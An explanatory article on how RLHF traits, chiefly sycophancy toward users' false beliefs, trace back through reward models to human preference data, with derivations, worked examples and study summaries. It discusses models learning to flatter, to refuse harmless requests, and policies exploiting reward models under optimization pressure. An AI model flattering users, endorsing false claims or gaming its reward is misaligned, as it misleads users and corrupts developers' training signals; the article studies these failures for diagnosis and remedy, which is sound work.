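# Tracing the Traits of Reinforcement-Trained Language Models Back Through the Reward Model to Human Preference Data

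## What lies between a human comparison and a trained model's habits?

Large language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time by predicting what comes next. A model that has had only this basic training on internet text tends to continue a question with similar text, often without a clear answer. Developers therefore train it further, in stages called post-training. The stage that made chatbots popular is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer people choose, and the chatbot then learns to write answers that the second model scores highly. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (September 2026 edition), sees RLHF as mainly affecting style, giving answers the warmth and structure that users expect from an assistant.

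The same training also produces unintended habits. Models learn to flatter users, write long answers, put everything in bullet lists or refuse harmless requests. A trait is a tendency of this kind that can be measured across many prompts, for instance by the share of users' false claims that the model agrees with. A single flattering answer doesn't establish a trait, since the same model may answer differently the next time. Tracing a trait to its origin requires working backward through the training and knowing what each stage passes to the next.

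### Two answers and a choice

Suppose a user writes that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon and asks which other buildings are. The model draws each token at random according to the probabilities it has computed, so developers can run it twice on the same prompt and get two different answers. One accepts the claim and suggests some large buildings. The other tells the user that nobody can see the Wall from the Moon with the naked eye. A rater reads both and marks the better one. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyzes cases of this form, in which the prompt conveys a false belief and the answer either endorses or corrects it.

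The preference data consists of many thousands of such choices, each recorded as a prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected one. Raters often enter more than that. In an early interface from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, they rated their preference on an eight-point scale with no middle value and could add notes. But Anthropic reduced the scale to a win or loss before training the reward model, and Lambert reports that other teams do the same.

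The choices in preference data do not always come from paid raters. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) used three datasets, and human annotators made the choices in only one. In another, the answer with more upvotes on the question site Stack Exchange counted as the winner. In the third, a language model wrote both answers, one of them under instructions meant to make it worse, such as to be unhelpful.

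A comparison records which answer the rater chose but not why, and this limits everything that comes after. A rater may have picked the agreeing answer about the Moon because they believed the claim too, found the correction curt, liked the agreeing answer's first sentence and skimmed the rest, or clicked the wrong button. The record is the same in each case. Lambert points out that the chosen answer need only be better than the alternative, so both may be wrong. Who wrote the prompt may also matter. Lambert lists an open question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answers, given the risk that people favor answers that side with them.

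### What the reward model learns

Human raters can judge thousands of answers, but training needs scores for far more. Developers therefore train a reward model, which takes a prompt and any answer and returns a numerical score. They usually start with a copy of the language model and replace its word-prediction layer with a small layer that outputs a single number.

To connect scores with choices they assume the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Under it, the probability that one answer beats another is the logistic function, written σ, of the difference between their scores. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance. A lead of 0.4 gives the leader about 60%, and a lead of 2 about 88%. Training then adjusts the reward model until the recorded choices are as probable as it can make them, which amounts to minimizing this loss, averaged over all records:

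$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the chosen answer, $y_r$ the rejected answer and $r$ the score. If the reward model gives both Moon answers the same score, the loss on that record is 0.69. Scoring the chosen answer 2 points higher lowers the loss to 0.13, and scoring the rejected answer 2 points higher raises it to 2.13.

The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores, so a score of 3.1 means nothing by itself. Testing whether a reward model favors agreement therefore requires comparing its scores for answers to the same prompt. The size of the difference reflects how often raters prefer one answer to the other. If six in ten choose the agreeing answer, the difference that best fits their choices is about 0.4 in that answer's favor, whatever their reasons for choosing it.

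The reward model also has to score answers that no rater saw, so it must learn which features of the text went along with winning. Because the comparisons don't include the raters' reasons, it can learn the wrong ones. Suppose that in the preference data the agreeing answers also tended to be warmer. A reward model that scores warmth and one that scores agreement would then fit the data almost equally well, and the loss would do little to favor either. The difference would show only later, when they scored an answer that corrects the user warmly.

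### Training against the score

The language model in training is called the policy. Developers give it a prompt, let it write several answers, score each with the reward model, and adjust the policy's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable and low-scoring ones less so. They repeat this with fresh answers each time. Left unchecked, the process can drift into repeated text, sudden changes of language or other nonsense that happens to score well, so the usual objective contains a brake:

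$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average score of the answers that the policy $\pi$ writes. The second is a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the model from before this stage. KL divergence measures the distance between the two models' probabilities. In practice, trainers estimate it by averaging, over the sampled answers, the log-probability of each answer under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference model. The penalty is largest for answers that the reference model would almost never have written.

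The weight $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Singhal and colleagues used 0.04 as their standard value and 0.12 for a stricter variant, and found that larger values hindered convergence. (Lambert writes β for this weight, while Shapira and colleagues write 1/β, so a larger β in their paper means a weaker penalty.) Optimization pressure means how hard the training pushes toward high reward, and it increases with a weaker penalty or longer training.

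Developers can also use a reward model without changing the policy. In best-of-N sampling, they draw N answers to one prompt, score them and keep the top one. With scores of 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the user gets the first answer. The selection pressure grows with N. At N = 1 the user sees the model's ordinary behavior, and at large N the user mostly sees answers that the model seldom gives. Shapira and colleagues show that best-of-N shifts behavior in much the same way as KL-penalized training does, so developers can use it to see where a reward model would push a policy without doing a training run.

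Direct preference optimization, or DPO, which appeared in 2023, seems at first to leave nothing to examine between the data and the policy. It has no separate reward model. Developers train the policy directly on the recorded pairs, raising the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the reference model. But the KL-penalized objective above has an exact solution, and solving it backward gives the reward for which a policy would be optimal:

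$$r(x,y) = \lambda \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

This holds up to a term that is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels in any comparison. The DPO loss is the Bradley-Terry loss with this expression in place of the score, so DPO also fits an implicit reward model. Anyone who has the model from before and after DPO can compute this reward. If training has made the agreeing Moon answer twenty times as probable and $\lambda$ is 0.1, its implicit reward is 0.3. A real model never reaches the exact optimum, so for it the figure is an approximation.

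Reading the fixed set of answers that DPO learns from reveals only some of its effects. Training often lowers the probability of both answers in a pair, with a steeper drop for the rejected one, and Lambert cites work suggesting that the lost probability goes to behavior that appears nowhere in the dataset.

### How post-training looks in 2026

The sequence of example answers, reward model and reinforcement learning became standard with OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022. Developers have since added much reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks a mathematical result or runs tests on code, without using human preferences. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA's report on one of its open models, describes several stages of training on checkable tasks, followed by a separate RLHF stage. Half a year later, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes combining the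 two by mixing all kinds of prompts and sending each answer to whichever verifier or reward model fits it.

NVIDIA then made several specialist copies of the larger of the two models. One of them, the "alignment teacher", learned mainly by RLHF. In the last step, called on-policy distillation, the final model learned to match the specialists' token-by-token probabilities. Lambert finds the same step in the Chinese models Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 and adds that laboratories are far from unanimous about it. Distillation adds another link to trace. A chatty habit in the final model may come from the alignment teacher, in which case one would have to examine that teacher's reward.

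That reward combined several scores. NVIDIA's reward model compared each of the teacher's answers with a fixed answer from another open model, Gemma 4, and scored it on each item of a rubric, which is a list of criteria. The reward was the mean of those item scores, with a small penalty for long reasoning. A reward that combines scores in this way is called a composite reward. The scores can come from a reward model, rubric items, a judge model (a language model that grades answers) or penalties for format and length.

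As far as published recipes show, most current training uses a formula to combine several signals into one reward. *OPD Before RL* (2026) uses a judge model to assess each answer against a rubric's criteria, then adds up the weighted verdicts. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) subtracts up to 0.5 from a judge's rubric score when an answer runs too long. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes a reward for tool use that starts from the share of required criteria an answer meets and subtracts a term for prohibitions it violates. OpenAI publishes less detail, but wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it runs reinforcement learning with reward signals from many sources, and that their "relative weighting" helps shape the resulting behavior.

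With a composite reward, the agreeing Moon answer can get the higher reward for more than one reason. The reward model may score it higher, it may earn points on a rubric item for friendliness, or it may avoid a length penalty because it is shorter than a careful correction.

### Why one has to question the reward

Suppose a model went along with false claims 10% of the time before reinforcement learning and 30% of the time afterward. If the change had come from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, the obvious step would be to search the examples. If many of them agreed with mistaken users, they would probably be the source.

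Reinforcement learning leaves no such text to search, because the policy trains on answers it has just written. In the main reinforcement-learning stage of Nemotron 3.5 Super, NVIDIA used batches of 8,192 and took the model after 120 updates, which comes to at least about a million answers. Someone who had kept them all could watch agreement become more common from one batch to the next, but the answers alone would not show why. The policy already gave agreeing answers some of the time, and the scores decided which of its answers became more frequent.

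The first step of a trace is therefore to check whether the reward favors the policy's trait. For the Moon example, this means taking many prompts that contain a false belief, collecting answers that agree with the belief and answers that correct it, and comparing their scores on each prompt. If the reward combines several scores, this comparison covers each score separately.

The second step is to trace the reward model's preference back to the preference data and find out whether the raters chose agreeing answers more often, or whether those answers won for some other quality that the reward model then confused with agreement. This step applies only to scores fitted to comparisons. It doesn't apply to a length penalty, for example, because a developer chose that number directly. Shapira and colleagues cover the same two links in the order training runs, first from the raters' bias to the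 learned reward and then from the reward to the policy.

When a developer releases a reward model, outsiders can take the first step by running it on new answers. The second step requires the human comparisons themselves and some knowledge of how the raters worked. According to Lambert, no open model as of 2026 comes with fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. NVIDIA's HelpSteer collections are the largest recent sets of human comparisons that accompany released models.

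## How does a slight tilt in the comparisons become a strong habit?

Suppose raters choose an answer that agrees with a false claim about the Great Wall over one that corrects it 55% of the time. Even with a preference this slight, a policy trained on their choices can end up agreeing with most false claims. Shapira and colleagues worked out when this happens and how large the effect gets.

### The policy that training aims for

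With $\beta = 1/\lambda$ as the measure of optimization pressure, the policy that maximizes the KL-penalized objective is

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z_\beta(x)}, \qquad Z_\beta(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)}\big[e^{\beta r(x,y)}\big]$$

Each answer has its old probability times a factor that grows exponentially with its score, and dividing by $Z_\beta$ makes the probabilities add up to one. To check that no other policy does better, solve this formula for $r$ and substitute the result into the objective. For any policy $\pi$, the objective then becomes

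$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log Z_\beta(x) - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\beta(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi_\beta$, so $\pi_\beta$ is the best policy.

The amplification arises because, if one answer scores $d$ points more than another, this optimum multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by $e^{\beta d}$. Take a prompt on which 40% of the reference model's answers agree with the false belief, and suppose that when one answer agrees and the other corrects the belief, raters pick the agreeing answer 55% of the time. The score difference that fits their choices is $\ln(0.55/0.45)$, or 0.20. Assume for now that all agreeing answers have the same score, and all correcting answers too. The odds of agreement start at 40 to 60, and training multiplies them by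 $(0.55/0.45)^\beta$. At $\beta = 1$ this multiplies them by the raters' odds once, and at $\beta = 10$ it does so ten times, for a total factor of about 7.4.

| β | λ | Agreement, starting from 40% | Agreement, starting from 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 45% | 1.2% |
| 5 | 0.2 | 65% | 2.7% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 83% | 7% |
| 25 | 0.04 | 99% | 60% |

The raters' preference is the same in every row. The last row uses Singhal and colleagues' standard penalty weight. With their stricter weight of 0.12, a start of 40% would rise to 78%. These figures apply to a real run only if its scores stay on the Bradley-Terry scale and the run gets close to the optimum.

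### The covariance theorem

Real answers don't fall into two groups with one score each, so the theorem of Shapira and colleagues covers any distribution of scores and any trait. Let $g(x,y)$ be 1 if an answer has the trait and 0 if it lacks it. (It can also be a graded measure.) The change in the average of $g$ between the reference model and the optimum is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big(g,\; e^{\beta r}\big)}{Z_\beta(x)}$$

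The proof starts from the average of $g$ under the new policy, which is $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g\,e^{\beta r}]/Z_\beta$. Subtracting the old average gives $(\mathbb{E}[g\,e^{\beta r}] - \mathbb{E}[g]\,\mathbb{E}[e^{\beta r}])/Z_\beta$, whose numerator is the covariance of $g$ and $e^{\beta r}$ under the reference model. A trait therefore becomes more common exactly when the reference model's answers with that trait have a higher average weight than its answers overall. The covariance and $Z_\beta$ depend only on the reference model and the reward, so in principle one can compute the shift before any training.

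For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, the right-hand side becomes $p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)/Z_\beta$. Here $p$ is the share of the reference model's answers with the trait, $m_1$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ among those answers, and $m_0$ is the same average among the rest. The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest at $p = 0.5$ and close to zero when the reference model almost always corrects the user. Shapira and colleagues infer from this that a model confident in its own knowledge is practically safe from the effect. The last column of the table is consistent with this at weak pressure, but at $\beta = 25$ the same slight preference raises agreement from 1% to 60%.

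When $\beta$ is small, $e^{\beta r}$ is close to $1 + \beta r$, and the change in the trait is approximately

$$\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(g, r) = \beta\, p(1-p) \times \text{reward gap}$$

The reward gap is the average score of answers with the trait minus the average score of answers without it, on the same prompt. In the example, the approximation gives a rise of 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.20, or 4.8 percentage points, at $\beta = 1$, and the exact formula gives 4.9. At $\beta = 10$, the approximation gives 48 points and the exact formula gives 43.

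The reward gap is easy to measure, so it is the natural quantity to check in the first step of a trace, but its sign determines the direction of the change only under weak pressure. As $\beta$ grows, the exponential gives more of the weight to the highest-scoring answers in each group, and the group averages stop mattering. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which every agreeing answer scores 1 and nearly every correction scores 0, except for a rare correction with a very high score. In this case, weak pressure raises agreement, but strong pressure lowers it because the policy shifts toward the rare correction.

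Best-of-N sampling has a covariance formula too, and it is exact for the sampling procedure itself, with no assumption about training. Let $U(y)$ be the share of the reference model's answers that score no higher than $y$. An answer wins if the other $N-1$ draws all score lower, which happens with probability $U(y)^{N-1}$, and the resulting change in the trait is

$$N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big(g,\; U^{N-1}\big)$$

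This formula uses only the ranking of the scores, so a gap of 0.002 has the same effect as a gap of 0.20. In the example, every agreeing answer outranks every correction, so best-of-4 returns a correction only if all four draws are corrections. That happens 0.6⁴, or 13%, of the time. The other 87% of the time, the user gets an agreeing answer.

Scores from a real reward model overlap, and then best-of-N behaves quite differently. Suppose the scores in both groups follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and the gap is still 0.20. Best-of-4 then raises agreement only from 40% to about 45%. The KL-penalized optimum has the same agreement rates as in the table, because an equal spread in both groups cancels out of $m_1/m_0$. So a small effect under best-of-N doesn't rule out a large one in a long training run. (The optimum is also less realistic here. At $\beta = 10$ its typical answer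 would score ten standard deviations above the reference model's average, and no training run would come across such answers by sampling.)

### The same law, one update at a time

Training moves the policy in many small updates, and the covariance law holds for each of them. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derives the law by treating the model's possible answers as a population under selection. If $\omega$ is an answer's probability after an update divided by its probability before, the change in the average trait is $\mathrm{Cov}(\omega, g)$. This is the selection term of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next. The formula holds for any training algorithm, and substituting $\omega = e^{\beta r}/Z_\beta$ gives the theorem above.

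Their experiment involved no human raters. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on arithmetic questions with four options and rewarded it only for correct answers. Except in a control run, each prompt included a hint that another person had suggested one of the options. The hint was correct 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run. After 100 updates, the models whose training hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in a test. The models trained with less accurate hints or none showed almost no such tendency. The sum of the per-update covariances matched the measured change in this tendency to within 0.033, on a scale where 1 means always switching to the hinted answer.

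With four options, a hint that is right 25% of the time is no better than a guess. When hints were right much more often than that, answers that followed them earned more reward on average, and both hint-following and accuracy increased. A reward can therefore increase agreement without rewarding it directly, as long as answers that agree tend to have whatever the reward measures.

Soubki and colleagues say that their equation explains a change but does not forecast it, because computing $\omega$ requires the updated model. Shapira and colleagues' formula does forecast changes, but only for a policy at the exact optimum. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by the AI safety organization Apollo Research with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

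### From the raters' choices to the reward gap

The reward gap itself has to come from somewhere. To isolate what the raters contribute, Shapira and colleagues assume unlimited comparisons and a reward model flexible enough to give any answer any score. The Bradley-Terry loss on a pair is then lowest when the predicted probability that one answer wins equals the share of raters who choose it. If the raters' choices really do follow the Bradley-Terry model, one set of scores achieves this for every pair at once, and for an agreeing answer $y_1$ and a correcting answer $y_0$

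$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_0) = \ln \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{1 - P(y_1 \succ y_0)}$$

where $P(y_1 \succ y_0)$ is the share of raters who prefer the agreeing answer. The right-hand side is the log-odds that it wins. Now average both sides over all mixed pairs. The left side becomes the reward gap. The right side is what Shapira and colleagues call the mixed-pair bias statistic, the average log-odds that the answer with the trait wins. Under these assumptions the two are equal, so the raters' choices on mixed pairs fix both the sign and the size of the gap.

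The statistic concerns agreement with whatever the user believes, so it can be positive for users on both sides of a dispute. For example, a dataset that balances prompts from left-wing and right-wing users can still train a reward model to favor agreement.

Averaging log-odds can give the opposite answer from counting wins. Suppose one in ten agreeing answers is garbled. Raters pick a garbled one over a correction only 5% of the time, and they still pick the other agreeing answers 55% of the time. The log-odds are −2.94 for a 5% win rate and 0.20 for a 55% win rate, so the average reward gap is 0.9 × 0.20 − 0.1 × 2.94, or −0.11, even though raters split evenly over all mixed pairs. If the rates are 60% and 2% instead, agreeing answers win 54% of all mixed pairs and the gap is still slightly negative. Shapira and colleagues prove that agreeing answers can win arbitrarily close to 100% of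 the mixed pairs while the gap stays below zero, as long as the rare losses are lopsided enough.

Despite the reward gap of −0.11, training reduces agreement only when $\beta$ is below about a third. At larger values, the policy stops writing the garbled answers but keeps the other agreeing ones, which still outscore the corrections. At $\beta = 5$, agreement has risen from 40% to 62%. Using the reward gap alone to predict the change at these larger values would give the wrong direction, while comparing $m_1$ and $m_0$ at the value of $\beta$ in use would give the right one.

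In practice, estimating the log-odds for a pair takes many ratings of that pair, and a dataset may hold only one. An analyst then has to group similar pairs and use each group's win rate, which hides the kind of variation that mattered in the example.

The equality also fails when no set of scores can reproduce the raters' choices. Shapira and colleagues give an example with four answers, two agreeing (a and b) and two correcting (c and d). Most raters prefer b to d, d to c, and c to b. Because these preferences run in a circle, any scores must get some pair wrong. The mixed-pair statistic in their example is 0.32, which suggests a reward that favors agreement, but the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores have a gap of −0.07. Pooling raters with different priorities can produce such circles even when every rater is rational.

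For this situation they prove a bound. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average difference, over mixed pairs, between the raters' actual win probability and the one the reward model implies, and suppose all these probabilities lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. Then

$$\text{reward gap} \;\geq\; B - \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}$$

where $B$ is the mixed-pair statistic. The bound is strict in practice. With $B = 0.20$ and win probabilities anywhere between 10% and 90%, it guarantees a positive gap only if the reward model's predictions are off by less than 1.8 percentage points on average. If the probabilities stay between 30% and 70%, the allowance is 4.2 points. Beyond that the gap may well still be positive, but the theorem no longer ensures it. For a slight tilt of this kind, then, one has to measure the gap in the reward model itself, since even good comparison data doesn't settle it.

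### How often real reward models tilt toward agreement

Shapira and colleagues measured it on questions from an existing sycophancy test set. In some prompts the user offered a wrong guess ("I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure"), and in others the user challenged the model's first answer and asked whether it was sure. For each prompt they generated 128 answers, half from a model instructed to support the user's stance and half from the same model instructed to put factual accuracy first. Three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons and with roughly 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, then scored the answers.

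The reward gap favored agreeing with the user on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts and correcting the user on the majority. It favored agreement slightly more often on the challenges than on the guesses, and the larger reward models did no better than the smallest. These percentages alone don't determine the overall effect of training, which also depends on the size of each gap and how often the reference model already agrees.

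Next they tested whether the sign of the gap predicts the direction in which agreement changes. They split the prompts by that sign and ran best-of-N with a different model, which received no special instructions. As N grew, agreement rose on the prompts with a positive gap and fell on those with a negative one. So gaps measured on one model's instructed answers predicted the direction of change in another model's ordinary answers. They also found that a published model agreed with users more often after reinforcement learning than before.

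This supports the first step of a trace but leaves the second untested, because Shapira and colleagues did not compute the mixed-pair statistic on the comparisons behind the three reward models. The measured gaps may also partly reflect a reward for an encouraging style rather than for agreement. An instruction to support the user changes an answer's tone as well as its content, and they did not control for length, warmth or assertiveness. Some prompts also contain nothing to correct, such as one printed in the paper that asks for the model's favorite color and suggests blue.

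### A penalty that cancels the tilt

The theory also yields a remedy. Shapira and colleagues look for a policy that agrees with false beliefs no more often than the reference model does, and among all such policies they choose the one closest in KL divergence to the ordinary optimum. They prove that there is exactly one, and that a developer reaches it by running the same training with a fixed penalty $c$ subtracted from the score of every agreeing answer on a prompt that contains a false belief:

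$$c(x) = \max\Big\{0,\; \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\Big\}$$

Subtracting $c$ from the rewards of the agreeing answers multiplies $m_1$ by $e^{-\beta c}$, and this value of $c$ brings it down to $m_0$, where the covariance is zero. In the first example the penalty is 0.20, the same as the gap, and agreement stays at 40% at any $\beta$. In the example with the garbled answers, the penalty at $\beta = 5$ is 0.18, even though the average gap is negative. Because all agreeing answers lose the same amount, the penalty doesn't change their probabilities relative to one another. A separate penalty for each prompt would be impractical, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all false-belief prompts, which keeps agreement at its old level on average.

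They did not train a model with this penalty, but they point to earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman, who subtracted an agreement signal from the reward and got less sycophancy under best-of-N. The signal is hard to build because a detector must judge during training whether each answer endorses the user's belief, which users often only imply. A policy trained against the detector will find answers that endorse the belief in ways it misses. The developer must also know which prompts contain a false belief, or the penalty will punish agreeing with users who are right. Even a perfect penalty only stops training from increasing sycophancy, so if the reference model agrees with false beliefs 40% of the time, the trained model still will.

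### Why raters would tilt at all

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that raters are more likely to prefer an answer when it matches the user's views. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may like the supportive tone without sharing the belief, or may share the belief and choose the answer they think is true.

If the second reason matters much, the tilt should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because that person certainly shares the prompt's belief. This makes Lambert's open question about who should judge more specific. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that data from people who judge answers to their own prompts yields more sycophantic rewards and policies than data from independent raters, but they do not test this. A test would need a dataset that records who wrote each prompt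 and who rated its answers, so that researchers could compute the mixed-pair statistic separately for prompt writers and independent raters.

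## Does a given trait come from the raters, the reward model or the optimization?

Training amplifies whatever earns high reward, whether or not the raters prefer it. A policy may therefore agree with false claims for any of three reasons. The raters may really prefer answers that agree (faithful rater preference). The reward model may have learned a stand-in for what the raters valued, and so reward agreement more than they would (reward model misgeneralization). Or the policy may have found high-scoring answers unlike any the raters judged, whose scores no longer reflect their quality (policy exploitation). The remedies differ. For example, collecting more choices from the same raters does not correct a preference they really have.

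### Three checks on one trait

To find out why a policy agrees with false beliefs, a developer needs counterfactual pairs, which are two versions of an answer edited to differ, as far as possible, in only one attribute. For the question about the Great Wall, one version would endorse the claim and the other would correct it, with the same length, tone and layout. Pairs taken straight from the preference data won't isolate the effect of agreement, because the agreeing answers may also be warmer or shorter.

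The developer shows these pairs to raters who did not label the training data but follow the same instructions. If they pick the agreeing version more than half the time, raters do prefer agreement. The developer then scores the same pairs with the reward model and uses the logistic function to convert each score difference into a probability that the agreeing version wins. If the average probability is higher than the share of raters' choices that went to the agreeing version, the excess is misgeneralization.

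Suppose the raters choose the agreeing version 55% of the time on every pair, and the reward model's scores imply 70%. The log-odds are 0.20 and 0.85, so the raters account for 0.20 of the reward gap and misgeneralization for the other 0.65. With agreement at 40% before training and β = 5, the raters' part alone would raise agreement to 65%, and the whole gap would raise it to 98%.

Counting how often the reward model scores the agreeing version higher, instead of using its win probabilities, can misrepresent how well it matches the raters. If raters pick the agreeing version 60% of the time on every pair, a reward model that has learned this exactly scores that version 0.4 higher on every pair. The count is then 100%, so a perfect reward model appears to exaggerate the raters' preference. For traits that raters mostly reject, the count errs the other way and makes the reward model appear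 to favor the trait less than the raters do.

Policy exploitation appears only under optimization. To look for it, the developer saves the policy at several points in training, or runs best-of-N at several values of N. Fresh raters then compare the answers from each point or value of N with the reference model's. If the average reward keeps rising while the raters' approval falls, the policy may be exploiting the reward model.

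That pattern doesn't prove exploitation, since a reward model that misjudges ordinary answers also produces it. Telling the two apart requires knowing which answers the reward model and the raters disagree about. Suppose that late in training the policy opens every answer with a paragraph congratulating the user, which no answer in the preference data did. If the reward model and the raters agree about the reference model's answers and differ only over these new ones, the policy is producing a kind of answer the reward model never learned to judge.

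### Where raters and reward models disagree

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, compared raters with reward models on five features: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They used 100 questions for each feature. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote between two chatbots' answers. Each sycophancy question expressed an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy, and the vagueness questions were about research on language processing.

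OpenAI's GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote the answer to add the feature, and then rewrote that version to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewrites, not the original, so that both sides would have any side effects of rewriting. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Online workers judged four of the features, and the researchers judged vagueness because the questions required expertise. Four open reward models with about 2 to 27 billion parameters scored the same pairs. All four had been trained on the Skywork collection of about 80,000 comparisons.

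Raters and reward models both favored the more structured version in about nine of ten pairs, and they differed on only 13% of the pairs. If a policy trained on these reward models writes lists in response to questions of this kind, it would be following a preference that the raters share.

The reward models misgeneralized on length and jargon. They scored the longer version higher in 60% of pairs, but raters chose it in only 34%. They scored the version with more jargon higher in 48% of pairs, but raters chose it in only 21%. The problem with counting can't explain these differences, because raters mostly rejected both features, and a faithful reward model would have favored them even less often than the raters did. On jargon, the reward models disagreed with the raters in more than half the pairs. Two judges choosing independently at those rates would disagree in 49%, so the reward models'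 choices were essentially uninformative about what the raters wanted. The result for vagueness was similar, with disagreement also above 50%.

The results for sycophancy are harder to interpret. Raters chose the flattering version about half the time and the reward models slightly less often, but the two disagreed on 41% of individual pairs. This disagreement may be weak evidence about the reward models, because the raters agreed with each other no more than chance would predict. Their agreement was 74% on a measure that counts a unanimous vote as 100% and a two-to-one vote as 67%, and three raters voting at random would average 75%. Agreement on length was no better, at 72%, so the raters' overall rate of choosing each feature is more informative than their verdict on any single pair.

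In the rewritten pairs, the correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for the raters, averaged over the five features.

To see where the reward models got their preferences, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the Skywork comparisons. Lists had won 65.5% of the pairs in which only one answer was a list, and answers with jargon had won 54.4% of the pairs in which only one used jargon. Yet raters rejected jargon in about four of five rewritten pairs. Plausibly, jargon in ordinary answers tends to accompany expertise or detail, which raters do value, and the reward model learned to favor the jargon along with them. The researchers also suggest that an isolated feature is more noticeable. Language models made some of the choices in the Skywork collection, so its "raters" are not all people.

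They tried to correct this by adding counterfactual data. They took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the losing answer, and labeled the original winner as better than this new version. They then trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature. On average, disagreement with the raters fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the gap between how often the reward models and the raters chose the feature fell from 20.5 to 10 percentage points.

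Nearly all the drop in disagreement was on vagueness (23 points) and jargon (17 points). Disagreement on length fell by 3 points, well within the margin of error. On structure, it rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, also within the margin of error, but a rise would be expected because there was no misgeneralization to repair and the new records taught the reward models to go against something the raters liked. The researchers did not train a policy on the repaired reward models, so the effect on a chatbot's behavior is unknown.

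Newer reward models have similar problems. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five, including some of the best available, on questions with known answers. When the correct answer began by admitting uncertainty, the models' accuracy in choosing it over a wrong answer fell by 22.6% on average. Several newer models also penalized long answers, apparently because their developers had overcorrected for length. However, these tests measured correctness, and raters may also dislike hedged answers. Without raters' choices on the same pairs, we can't tell how much of the penalty for hedging is misgeneralization.

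### What happens as the pressure grows

Checking for policy exploitation takes many human judgments, because people must judge answers at every level of optimization pressure. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this by replacing the raters with a fixed "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always choosing the one it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller reward models on these labels, optimized policies against those models, and used the gold model to measure the true quality of the results.

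The smaller model's score kept rising with optimization, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, two formulas fit the change in the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The coefficients $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the size of the reward model. Under best-of-N, the gold score peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning, it peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula from data with N up to 1,000 and then confirmed it with N up to 60,000.

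Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A larger policy did not exploit the reward model more, since its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A KL penalty didn't improve the gold score at a given KL divergence, so it acted like early stopping.

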